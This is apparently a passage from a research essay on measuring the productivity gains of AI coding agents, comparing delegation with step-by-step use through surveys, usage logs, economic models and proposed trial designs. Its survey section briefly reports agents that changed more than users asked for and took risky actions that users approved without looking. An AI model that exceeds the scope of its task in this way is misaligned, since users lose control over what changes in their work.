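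The method can also record impossibly long days when no one uses AI. Epoch AI divides a pull request's hours equally among the days when its author made commits. If an engineer works by hand for three eight-hour days and commits everything at once on the third, the method records 24 hours for that day and none for the others. This affects the level of the estimates more than the trend, unless commit habits changed as agents became common, which they might have if agents deliver more work in a single commit.

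The estimates are uncertain. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI calls the result only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI, engineers would build less or build differently. The data also don't distinguish a 24-hour day that came from delegated work from one that came from many short exchanges with an agent.

### Asking people about value

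Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed and value. The speed question concerned how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. METR put the value question in three ways, asking respondents:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work
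- how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. Task substitution predicts higher answers for speed than for value, though METR had expected an even larger gap. The questions about months and about the fraction should give equivalent answers, since someone who needs two months without AI to match one month's work with it produces half as much without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which is a reason for caution.

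METR also used one form of the value question to ask about other years. The median respondent put uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. The 2025 figure is close to what participants in METR's first trial believed at the time, although the trial measured a slowdown. People's memories of 2025 may therefore contain the same error, and nobody has a matching measurement for 2026.

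METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value answers of ten or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It could not judge the remaining two.

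METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have known about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it, perhaps too much. Their work may also offer fewer opportunities to benefit from AI.

The sample limits how far the medians apply to other workers. METR recruited people through GitHub, universities, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, but on average they had used agents for only seven months. The medians also combine people who delegate whole projects with people who ask for one function at a time, and both can report a value uplift of 2.

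### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that it still implies a large gain, but others at METR disagree.

Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, reading and discussion. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, the output of code grows by a factor *M*, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then

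uplift = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. A researcher would achieve as much as if she did all her work 2.83 times as fast.

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other work is 1. Kwa shows that the answer changes little with other values, so long as code output has risen eightfold and researchers divide their time well.

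| σ | Speedup in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without other work (low σ), researchers should spend less time coding as it gets faster. Coding must then have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and they would have much more time for other work. If code can easily replace other work (high σ), researchers should spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

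Very low values of σ are hard to reconcile with the eightfold figure. At 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues estimated from public code, coding would have to be roughly 270 times as fast under Kwa's equations. This is not a direct contradiction, because the two elasticities describe different parts of the work. But it suggests that either extra code is more useful at Anthropic than in public projects, or much of the extra code is not equivalent to the old code.

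The result is more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets it at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. In the simple model, the uplift is exactly 2 if the share was a third and about 1.5 if it was a fifth. Kwa acknowledges this uncertainty and says a fuller analysis should vary the share.

#### How much of the code is equivalent

Kwa also considers what happens if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. Under assumptions he finds reasonable, this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. A very uncertain estimate from METR's first trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is also true, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

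Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include charting the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely redoing a project's statistics for one quick check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun, whereas the model assumes that they divide their time to maximise research progress. After these objections, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5.

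Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks a single researcher's uplift could plausibly reach 2, but objects to relying so heavily on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, which sounds much lower than an uplift of 2.83 for researchers. Kwa replies that these are different quantities, because progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents do not supply. Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. On this view, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 to double the overall pace, so both the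 2.83 figure and Anthropic's statement could be true.

Kwa also argues that wordier code can't easily explain the growth since late 2025. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, and Kwa sees no sign that newer models are much wordier. But people may also have been reading less of what their agents wrote, and Kwa notes that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it. Line counts would then rise partly because researchers had moved from stepwise use to delegation, whether or not they achieved more. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by publishing how much of their time its researchers spend on code and how much of the merged code a person has read.

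## How users combine the two ways and choose between them

Most people who use coding agents hand over some tasks and keep others, and they often switch partway through. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they divide the work. Half of them used agents every day, and nearly three quarters used at least three different tools.

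### What developers hand over, approve and check

The developers' main reasons for working without an agent were that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59 percent), that they wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill (51 percent), and that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself (38 percent). The first and third reasons amount to an intuitive version of the cost model's break-even calculation. The second falls outside that model, which measures only the user's time and not what the user learns.

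Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents, when they used them, in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53 percent of developers chose a 4 or 5, and for planning, 34 percent did. But differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only about 2 percent. The task may matter more than that 2 percent, because the other 70 percent includes measurement error but also cases where one developer delegates tests and keeps the planning while her colleague does the reverse. "Testing" also covers tasks as different as a five-minute check and a month's overhaul.

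Developers were less careful about what agents do than about the code agents write. Most (63 percent) required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21 percent did so, and for using the internet or connected tools, 36 percent did. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code approved actions without looking closely about as often as the rest. Those who gave agents more autonomy did so more often and showed no sign of using more safeguards. Wu and colleagues point out that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar.

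Sixty-three percent checked the finished work against the requirements and 56 percent read through the changes, while only 38 percent relied on automated tests. Over two thirds agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents write. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

Developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a bad or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than they asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent stepped in to stop a risky command. Of the 175 who explained what would make them grant more autonomy, 66 percent wanted more reliable work, and 59 percent wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, limit what it could touch, or undo its mistakes. One developer said they would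 give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

These habits are self-reported, and nobody observed the developers at work. The survey also left out anyone who had tried agents and given up on them. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and a few respondents who identified themselves as bots.

### What usage logs classify

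Logs don't rely on users' memories, but researchers still have to decide what to count. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, the time Claude works before it stops. A faster model shortens the turn for the same delegated task, even though the user is delegating just as many decisions. A turn also ends when Claude asks a question, and a good question three minutes in may save the user an hour of repair. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of the stops sampled), and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

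The reasons for interrupting roughly match the survey results. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17 percent). In 7 percent of cases, the user wanted to take the next step herself.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into "automation" and "augmentation". These categories don't match delegated and stepwise use, although the Anthropic web page for the index describes the choice as delegating to Claude or collaborating with it. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives a plain instruction, such as to translate a document, or if she and Claude go through a "feedback loop", as when she asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version. A feedback loop is stepwise use, because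 the user requests a small piece of work, checks it and makes a new request. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, iterates on a task or gets feedback.

The January 2026 edition covers conversations from November 2025. For its new measures, including one of Claude's autonomy, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. Augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, while automation dominated in traffic from other companies' software. The September 2025 edition put automation at 77 percent of such business use, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai. The June edition gives no overall split.

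Business software sends requests without a person typing them. A program that has Claude read 10,000 invoices can add 10,000 automated uses, even though a person decided only once, months earlier, to build it. The website figure, in contrast, can miss delegation that happens elsewhere. In its coverage of the March 2026 edition, The Decoder reported that coding was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code and other uses outside the website. If people move their longest tasks there, augmentation's share of website use could rise even as people delegate more overall.

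The June edition found that people delegate more in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, and it was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and some of the difference remained when both products ran Claude Sonnet. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code, or Claude Code may lead people to delegate, and the logs fit both explanations. The logs also don't show whether people read the posts before publishing them.

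### Delegation inside Anthropic

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it.

That second figure is easy to misread. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offers answers in bands 20 percentage points wide, so someone who delegates nothing gives the same answer as someone who delegates one day's work a week. Some respondents may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean work that needs no checking, while others allowed for light oversight. Delegated use as defined here includes judging the result, so it could have made up a much larger share of their work than they reported.

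The engineers gave Claude tasks that were self-contained, easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept design decisions and matters of "taste" for themselves. One engineer rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand. The engineers' answers weren't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

A year later the company had far more agents at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. Employees responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of agents.

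Agents now often wait for people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input, though this figure does not measure how long the delays lasted. But *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) summarises the study as finding that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. It adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

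Adding more agents may make very little difference. In the cost model's worked example, a fourth agent added nothing to a day's output. With six, each agent would be idle about 80 percent of the time, even though the user never stopped working.

### One session that uses both ways

Suppose the programmer who needs an export button works in five stages. The minutes are invented.

1. *Plan together (8 minutes).* She has the agent read the code and propose a plan, without letting it edit anything. It asks whether the file should include cancelled orders. She hadn't thought about that, and says yes.
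2. *Approve the plan (2 minutes).* She removes a settings page that nobody needs and adds that the existing tests must still pass.
3. *Let the agent run (25 minutes).* She answers messages.
4. *Inspect (12 minutes).* She reads the changes, exports a few orders and sees that the dates are in the wrong format. She asks for a correction and checks it.
5. *Finish by hand (3 minutes).* She rewords the label on the button.

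She has spent 25 minutes of attention over 50 minutes of elapsed time. The first, second and fourth stages contain short exchanges, as in stepwise use, and she delegated the third. Researchers could correctly describe the session in several ways.

| What researchers record | Result for this session |
|---|---|
| Product | Agent |
| Longest turn | 25 minutes, far above the median |
| Decisions | Mostly hers in planning, mostly the agent's in execution |
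| Economic Index pattern | Automation or augmentation, depending on which part the classifier weighs more |

None of these records shows that the question in the first stage prevented the missing orders, or that she needed 12 minutes to inspect the result. The record of decisions comes closest, but it gives only two shares for the whole session and omits the order of events. A user who plans first and then lets the agent run could have the same shares as one who lets the agent run first and then spends an hour changing the plan.

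Using one label for both kinds of session can also make a change in habits look like an improvement in the tool. If the button would take 60 minutes by hand, the planned session saves 35 minutes of attention. A colleague who skips the planning spends two minutes on a prompt and ten checking the result, but seven times in ten he has to do the whole task by hand, so he saves only six minutes on average. If half of all "agent" sessions are like hers and half like his, the average saving is about 20 minutes per task. If the share of planned sessions rises to 80 percent, the average rises to about 29 minutes, although neither the agent nor the tasks have changed.

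### The case for short steps

Users who check each step catch a mistake before anything depends on it. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervened mainly because of misunderstandings and bad approaches, which do the most damage when they happen early.

Short steps also let users find out what they want, as with the cancelled orders. In Anthropic's logs, 5 percent of interruptions came from users changing the requirements midway. That figure leaves out users who change their minds after seeing a result, because they write another prompt instead of interrupting.

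The third advantage of working step by step is that users understand the work better. One Anthropic engineer interviewed in 2025 used Claude only in ways that left him with "full understanding of what it's doing". Another said that people who debug by hand learn how the system works by reading code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that they miss this when Claude goes straight to the cause of a bug. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. These accounts predate the current models, but in the 2026 survey, 12 percent of developers still kept agents under close supervision even for testing, the activity where high autonomy was most common.

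### The case for delegation

Andrej Karpathy recommended small steps in his June 2025 keynote but changed his own practice within six months. He told Sarah Guo on the podcast No Priors that "something flipped" in December, when he went from mostly writing code himself to delegating to agents. The "80/20" he gives for the split is unclear in the transcript, but he adds that he has probably not typed a line of code since.

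His reason is that the user has become the bottleneck. He now works in what he calls macro-actions, in which one agent gets a whole new feature, a second gets one that won't interfere with it, and a third does research or drafts a plan. He reviews the results as well as he can, depending on how much he cares about the code. He describes another developer, Peter Steinberger, who moves between about ten repositories while agents work for some 20 minutes at a time. By the fan-out formula, ten agents stay busy only if each needs no more than about 2.2 minutes of Steinberger's attention per round. That is enough time to write a short brief and glance at the result, but far too little to read a large change.

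In his AutoResearch project, Karpathy delegates almost all of the work to an agent. He gives it an objective, a measure of success and limits on what it may change, then lets it run experiments on training a small language model. He had already tuned the model by hand, drawing on two decades of experience, but the agent still found improvements overnight that he had missed. Checking the experiments took him almost no effort because a single number showed whether each one had worked. He was more cautious with his personal agent and did not give it access to his email or calendar, partly for security and privacy reasons.

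Delegation also lets people attempt more. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem at once, which few people would have the patience to do step by step. Some of this extra work may be Cadillac tasks.

Karpathy's account is good evidence that an expert can work this way, but not of how much more he gets done. He says that failures mostly feel like a "skill issue", meaning that he didn't give good enough instructions. Someone who believes this will keep delegating after a failure, even when the agent is at fault. Karpathy also finds it very stressful that he can always start another task while he waits.

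### Conditions that favour each

| | Favours short steps | Favours delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Becomes clear during the work | The user can state it beforehand |
| Checking | Needs close reading | A test or a quick look is enough |
| An error | Does serious or lasting harm | Is cheap to undo |
| Expertise | The user is still learning the subject | The user can write the brief and judge the result |
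| Length of run | Too short to start anything else | Long enough for other work, but not so long that failure is likely |

Expertise is the hardest of these to apply. Experts get more out of an agent. In a study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices at the task succeeded by this measure in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work and its estimated value, but Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who writes precise instructions may look more expert partly because the session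 is going well.

But experts also gain less from delegating, because they can do the task quickly by hand. A novice would save the most time but is the least able to tell whether the result is right. So delegation probably suits people who know a subject well enough to judge the work but would be slow to do it, such as an accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce but has never written a program.

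The conditions can also conflict. Moving a shop's orders to a new database has a clear goal and is easy to test, but a mistake could destroy the records. The programmer can delegate the writing of the program, have the agent try it on a copy of the records, where errors are easy to undo, and then go through the real move one step at a time.

### Skill and understanding

In a study presented at the software engineering conference ESEM, Awan (2026) found no sign that developers put in less productive effort after agents began contributing to their repositories. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after the agents' first contributions, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, using 11 measures of coding, testing and review. The amount of coding stayed stable, testing improved somewhat, and pull request descriptions became 76.8 percent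 longer.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Undetected AI use in those repositories could hide some of the agents' effect, as in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of projects. Agents can write long descriptions themselves, so the longer ones don't prove that developers took more care.

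A developer can also put in as much effort as before, writing just as many tests, and still understand the code less. In the laboratory, students who had supervised an agent understood their own programs less well. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, as running several agents requires, were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. The association is weak and doesn't establish which came first.

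In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June edition of the Economic Index, 68 percent said they learned more with AI, and the share was about the same among those who delegated more. Anthropic notes that skills can erode even while people feel they are learning, and people are poor judges of what they have stopped practising.

Engineers at Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision," in which supervising Claude takes the coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding. Some occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it. Others don't mind losing skills they no longer expect to need. No study has yet followed developers long enough to show who is right. Such a study would have to test what developers can do without AI, because their output with AI wouldn't show whether they had lost skills.

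### Whether better models will end the choice

One objection is that this pattern is temporary. If agents hardly ever fail, nobody will need to check each step, and people will work step by step only for enjoyment. Some evidence supports this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff had also begun to delegate more of the work they used to keep for themselves. Design and planning rose from 1 to 10 percent of their Claude Code use between February and August 2025.

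However good agents become, someone still has to specify the work and judge it. An agent can't work out whether this shop wants cancelled orders in its spreadsheet just by being better at writing code. A better agent will ask, as Claude already does more often on complex tasks, but the user still has to answer. Even with AutoResearch, Karpathy had to choose the objective and the limits. He and Guo discuss whether a model could write those instructions better than he can. It may well be able to, but it would still need some way to determine which results he wanted.

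The reply is strongest for work whose goal depends on the user's preferences or becomes clear only as she sees results. It is weak where a test is enough to judge the result, and there short steps will probably become rare. Elsewhere the steps may get bigger, so that a user who once checked each function checks a finished feature and then decides what to build next. Each of those steps would count as a delegated task today, but she would still direct the work from one step to the next.

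Greater reliability also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that people get less practice at noticing failures when a system fails less often. In Lijo's model, too, users check less as drafts get better. When a rare error occurs, being able to undo the agent's work may protect the user better than checking it.

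## How to compare the two ways fairly

People choose which tasks to delegate, so average results can rank the two ways of working in the wrong order. In this invented example, every task takes 60 minutes by hand. Some tasks are clear, meaning the user can state beforehand exactly what she wants, and others are unclear. The times are minutes of the user's attention.

| | Stepwise | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
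| Clear task | 20 | 24 |
| Unclear task | 48 | 60 |
| Tasks that users chose to do this way | 2 clear, 8 unclear | 9 clear, 1 unclear |
| Average per task | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Apparent speedup over working by hand | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Stepwise use is faster for both clear and unclear tasks, but delegation has a much lower average time because the people who delegated did mostly clear tasks. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If both groups had done five tasks of each kind, the averages would have been 34 minutes for stepwise use and 42 for delegation.

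The comparison could also mislead in the opposite direction. If delegation were faster on both clear and unclear tasks, but people delegated mostly unclear ones, stepwise use could look better.

Comparisons based on real work have the same weakness. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that sessions were most cost-efficient when the user and the agent wrote code together, and suggests that the push toward full autonomy may be counterproductive. But the users chose how to work, so they may have written code with the agent on tasks that would have cost little either way.

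The mix of tasks and people also affects the results of randomised trials. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found speedups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, compared with about 6 percent overall. Adjusting for the tasks and developers the trial may have missed raised the estimate to 20 percent, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high speedup.

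### A design that avoids the problem

In a fair trial, both groups would use the same model and the same tools, including the ability to edit files and run commands. Only the rules for using them would differ. In the stepwise group, the agent might stop after five minutes or one finished step, whichever came first, and wait for the user to check the result. In the delegated group, the user would write a brief, answer the agent's questions and otherwise leave it alone until it finished or two hours had passed.

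The rules have to cover when the user may step in, because the timing can change the result. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. In it, 302 customer service workers were randomly assigned to supervise an agent that handled standard enquiries, and 345 to answer all their customers themselves. Supervisors preserved the quality of service when an algorithm passed them a problem that the agent couldn't solve. They were less successful when it alerted them only after the customer had become frustrated, and they put less effort into those chats. Supervisors who took over earlier on their own judgment partly avoided these problems.

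The researchers would choose the tasks, include a known share of unclear ones, and randomly assign each task to be delegated to an agent or done step by step with AI. They could then report separate results for clear and unclear tasks, and a company could apply those results to its own mix of tasks.

Participants would need practice in their assigned way of working, or the trial would partly measure how quickly they learned it. They would also need other work to do while the agent runs, since a delegator who sits idle loses the main benefit of delegating. Researchers could give everyone a day's queue of tasks and count all the work they finished, because supervising an agent can change how people do the rest of their work. On Taobao, people supervising the agent switched away from their other chats less often and spent less time away from them.

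| What to record | How |
|---|---|
| Attention time | Screen recordings of briefing, watching, checking and repairing |
| Elapsed time | The clock, from the start of the task until someone accepts the result |
| Quality | Scores from people who don't know how the user worked |
| Reviewers' time | The minutes that colleagues spend reading and commenting |
| Later repairs | Time spent fixing or extending the work in the following months |

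Later repairs are the hardest to record, because a trial usually ends before anyone needs to change the code. Borg (2025) describes an experiment that addressed this problem, with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI and others without it, and new developers then had to build on the resulting code. A trial of delegation could do the same, and could also have the original users extend their own code, as Balepur and colleagues did.

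Security faults can also appear late. In *SWE-chat*, an automatic scanner flagged vulnerabilities in "vibe-coded" changes, where users left the coding to the agent, at 3.2 times the rate in changes that people and agents wrote together. The tasks may have differed here too, but a trial that recorded only time would miss such a gap.

Adding a third group that could switch freely between the two ways would be useful, since most users combine them. If this group did no better than the others, its members were probably not choosing well.

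If task times varied as much as in METR's first trial, researchers running such a trial would need about 360 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference between the two ways. To detect a 10 percent difference with the same probability, they would need about 1,300 tasks, compared with just over 800 in METR's second trial.

### Trials that assign the way of working

Several trials from 2026 assign at least part of the way people work, but none described below meets all these conditions. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying only who makes the intermediate decisions. In 20 experiments with 737 participants, GPT-5 wrote code to reproduce a picture of an animal. Over 15 rounds, an instructor compared the best drawing so far with the original and told GPT-5 what to change. The instructor was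 a person in some groups and another copy of GPT-5 in others.

Independent human raters saw little difference after the first round. By the last round, they clearly preferred the drawings from groups with human instructors, which had improved while the others had got worse. The researchers also mixed people and AI in fixed proportions. In the last three rounds, the average rating was about 2.7 when people led every round, 2.0 when they led half and 1.7 when they led none. GPT-5 could see the target throughout, so a missing brief doesn't explain its poor results. It averaged 755 words per instruction and people averaged 18, but limiting the length of its instructions didn't help.

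This is good evidence that human guidance between steps can improve the result, at least for drawing animals with a model from 2025. The experiments measured quality but not time, so they can't show whether the improvement was worth the extra attention. They also show why people should do the scoring. When GPT-5 rated the drawings, it found no overall difference between those guided by people and those guided by AI.

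*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 students' work during 20 minutes with Copilot's chat and 20 minutes with Cursor's agent. Each student used one tool on their own project and the other on an unfamiliar web application, with the pairing chosen at random. The researchers asked the students to let the agent make the changes. Performance did not differ significantly between the tools, but with so few students, only a very large difference would have shown up.

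The students checked the work differently with each tool. With the chat, they read code in 62 percent of the rounds between prompts on the unfamiliar application and 73 percent on their own projects. With the agent, the figures were 34 and 29 percent, and they checked the running program more often. Scalp electrodes indicated a higher mental load with the agent, whereas developers in Appelt and Glauben's experiment had reported a much lower workload with it. Part of the difference between the chat and the agent could come from their different editors and default models. Only three students had usable recordings for the agent on their own projects.

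In *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial planned for February 2026, Harvard Business School researchers set out to compare three options in a large company: agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent, and the standard version of Microsoft Copilot. The trial assigns the tool but not how closely people supervise it. In *Production with and by AI*, Conlon (2026) has participants make a web game with a coding agent and sell it to other participants. A sale price could measure value better than the amount of code does, but it would be hard to use for work inside a company.

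### METR's six alternatives

In February 2026, METR concluded that its second trial no longer gave a reliable signal and listed six other ways to study productivity. METR mainly wanted to compare work with AI to work without it, but each method could also help compare delegation with stepwise use.

| Alternative | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse, withhold tasks or leave them unfinished | Little time for long runs or later repairs |
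| Observational data | Nobody has to give up a tool | Users choose their tasks and their way of working |
| Questionnaires | They can include people who would refuse a trial | People have to guess how they would have done otherwise |
| Fixed tasks | Users can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
| Evaluations of agents | Researchers need not ask anyone to work without AI | The user's time is missing |
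| Randomising by developer | Users can't choose tasks according to whether AI is allowed | More people may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |

Intensive experiments are expensive if some people have to work without AI. At $150 an hour, a task costs $3,000 if it takes 20 hours by hand, and $300 if it takes two hours with AI. Comparing delegated with stepwise use avoids much of this cost because everyone keeps their AI tools. It should also reduce refusals, although people used to running several agents might refuse to work step by step.

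Observational studies are more convincing when they compare both ways of using AI on the same task. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Perplexity sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one to its search assistant and one to its agent, Computer. The agent worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the assistant. Matching the requests rules out large differences in what people initially asked for, but people still chose which product to use, and they may have wanted a more thorough answer from the agent. The agent's running time also doesn't measure how long people spent checking its work.

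Transcripts have a similar limitation, because people mostly give AI tasks they expect it to do well. METR (2026) suggests testing its transcript method against a randomised trial, to see whether the time savings estimated from transcripts predict those measured in the trial. If they did, researchers could use cheap transcripts between expensive trials.

For questionnaires, METR (2026) recommends prioritizing managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' output with less bias than the employees themselves. It also suggests making questions about the value of AI less hypothetical. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence. In a future survey, respondents might name the payment they would accept to go without AI tools for a month, and some would then actually lose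 access.

Fixed tasks solve the problem with the reversed ranking if some of the tasks are unclear. Researchers often write a complete description of each task, which does part of the delegator's work. Schutz and colleagues instead gave students screenshots of how the finished feature should look, so the students had to write the request themselves. A trial could go further and have someone play a customer who answers questions but doesn't volunteer every requirement.

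Evaluations can also include users. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who did office tasks with agents as assistants met more of the scoring criteria than agents working alone. Adding the experts' working time would show how much human labor that improvement took.

Randomising by developer lets people who delegate arrange a whole day around several agents. If researchers randomised each task instead, an agent might still be running when the user started a task she had to do step by step. But with randomisation by developer, a trial like METR's second would compare 57 people instead of more than 800 tasks, and a few unusually fast developers in one group could distort the result. Assigning each person a way of working for alternate weeks, in random order, would be a reasonable compromise.

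The models will have changed by the time the results appear, whatever the study's design. After a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with molecular biology, METR (2026) concluded that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It called for an additional series of randomised trials to check what benchmarks imply.

### A game about stronger agents

METR has also simulated delegation to agents that don't exist yet. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour game in which a manager and two researchers at METR played themselves. They pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, while everyone else had the technology of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

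The game covered two working days in four turns. In each turn, the players held a five-minute meeting and then had ten minutes to simulate about five hours of work. They entered their own actions and their agents' instructions in a spreadsheet, hour by hour. Kwa, the gamemaster, decided how well the agents did on tasks without a clear test of success.

Most people estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the agents of February 2026. Kwa advises against giving these estimates much weight. If a 17-fold increase in the time horizon makes people three times as fast, their speed grows roughly as the horizon to the power 0.39, so a tenfold increase in the horizon would make them about 2.5 times as fast.

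The game was more informative about how people would spend their time. Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so the players had to decide what was worth doing, keep track of the work and understand the results. They also had to plan ahead so that the agents had suitable long tasks to run overnight. By the second day, one researcher was spending all his time understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

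Kwa then sketched a research project that would take about 42 days but need only eight hours of work from agents. The rest of the time would go to experiments, collecting data from people, outside access and review, so even infinitely fast agents would shorten the project by at most eight hours. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, expected to work much like the head of a research laboratory, writing down his goals, commenting on the agent's draft and repeating, which is still stepwise use but with far larger steps.

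A game like this can help researchers find bottlenecks and decide what to record in a later trial, such as time spent waiting for other people. It can't measure a speedup, because the agents produced no real work to check. A player who set aside an hour to review a week's worth of code had to guess whether that was enough. Kwa also notes that the game was too coarse to simulate people switching between tasks every few minutes, which is one of the main drawbacks of running several agents.

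### Questions to ask about a published figure

1. *Which way of working did it measure?* The name of the tool is not enough. The tool in METR's first trial included an agent, but *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* points out that developers used it interactively, not autonomously.
2. *Compared with what?* A gain over working by hand can almost disappear if the users already had an AI editor.
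3. *On whose tasks?* If users chose which tasks to delegate, the figure partly reflects their choices. If researchers wrote the tasks, they may also have written the brief.
4. *Counting whose time?* Delegation can halve the user's attention time without reducing elapsed time, and it can move the checking to a colleague whose time nobody records.
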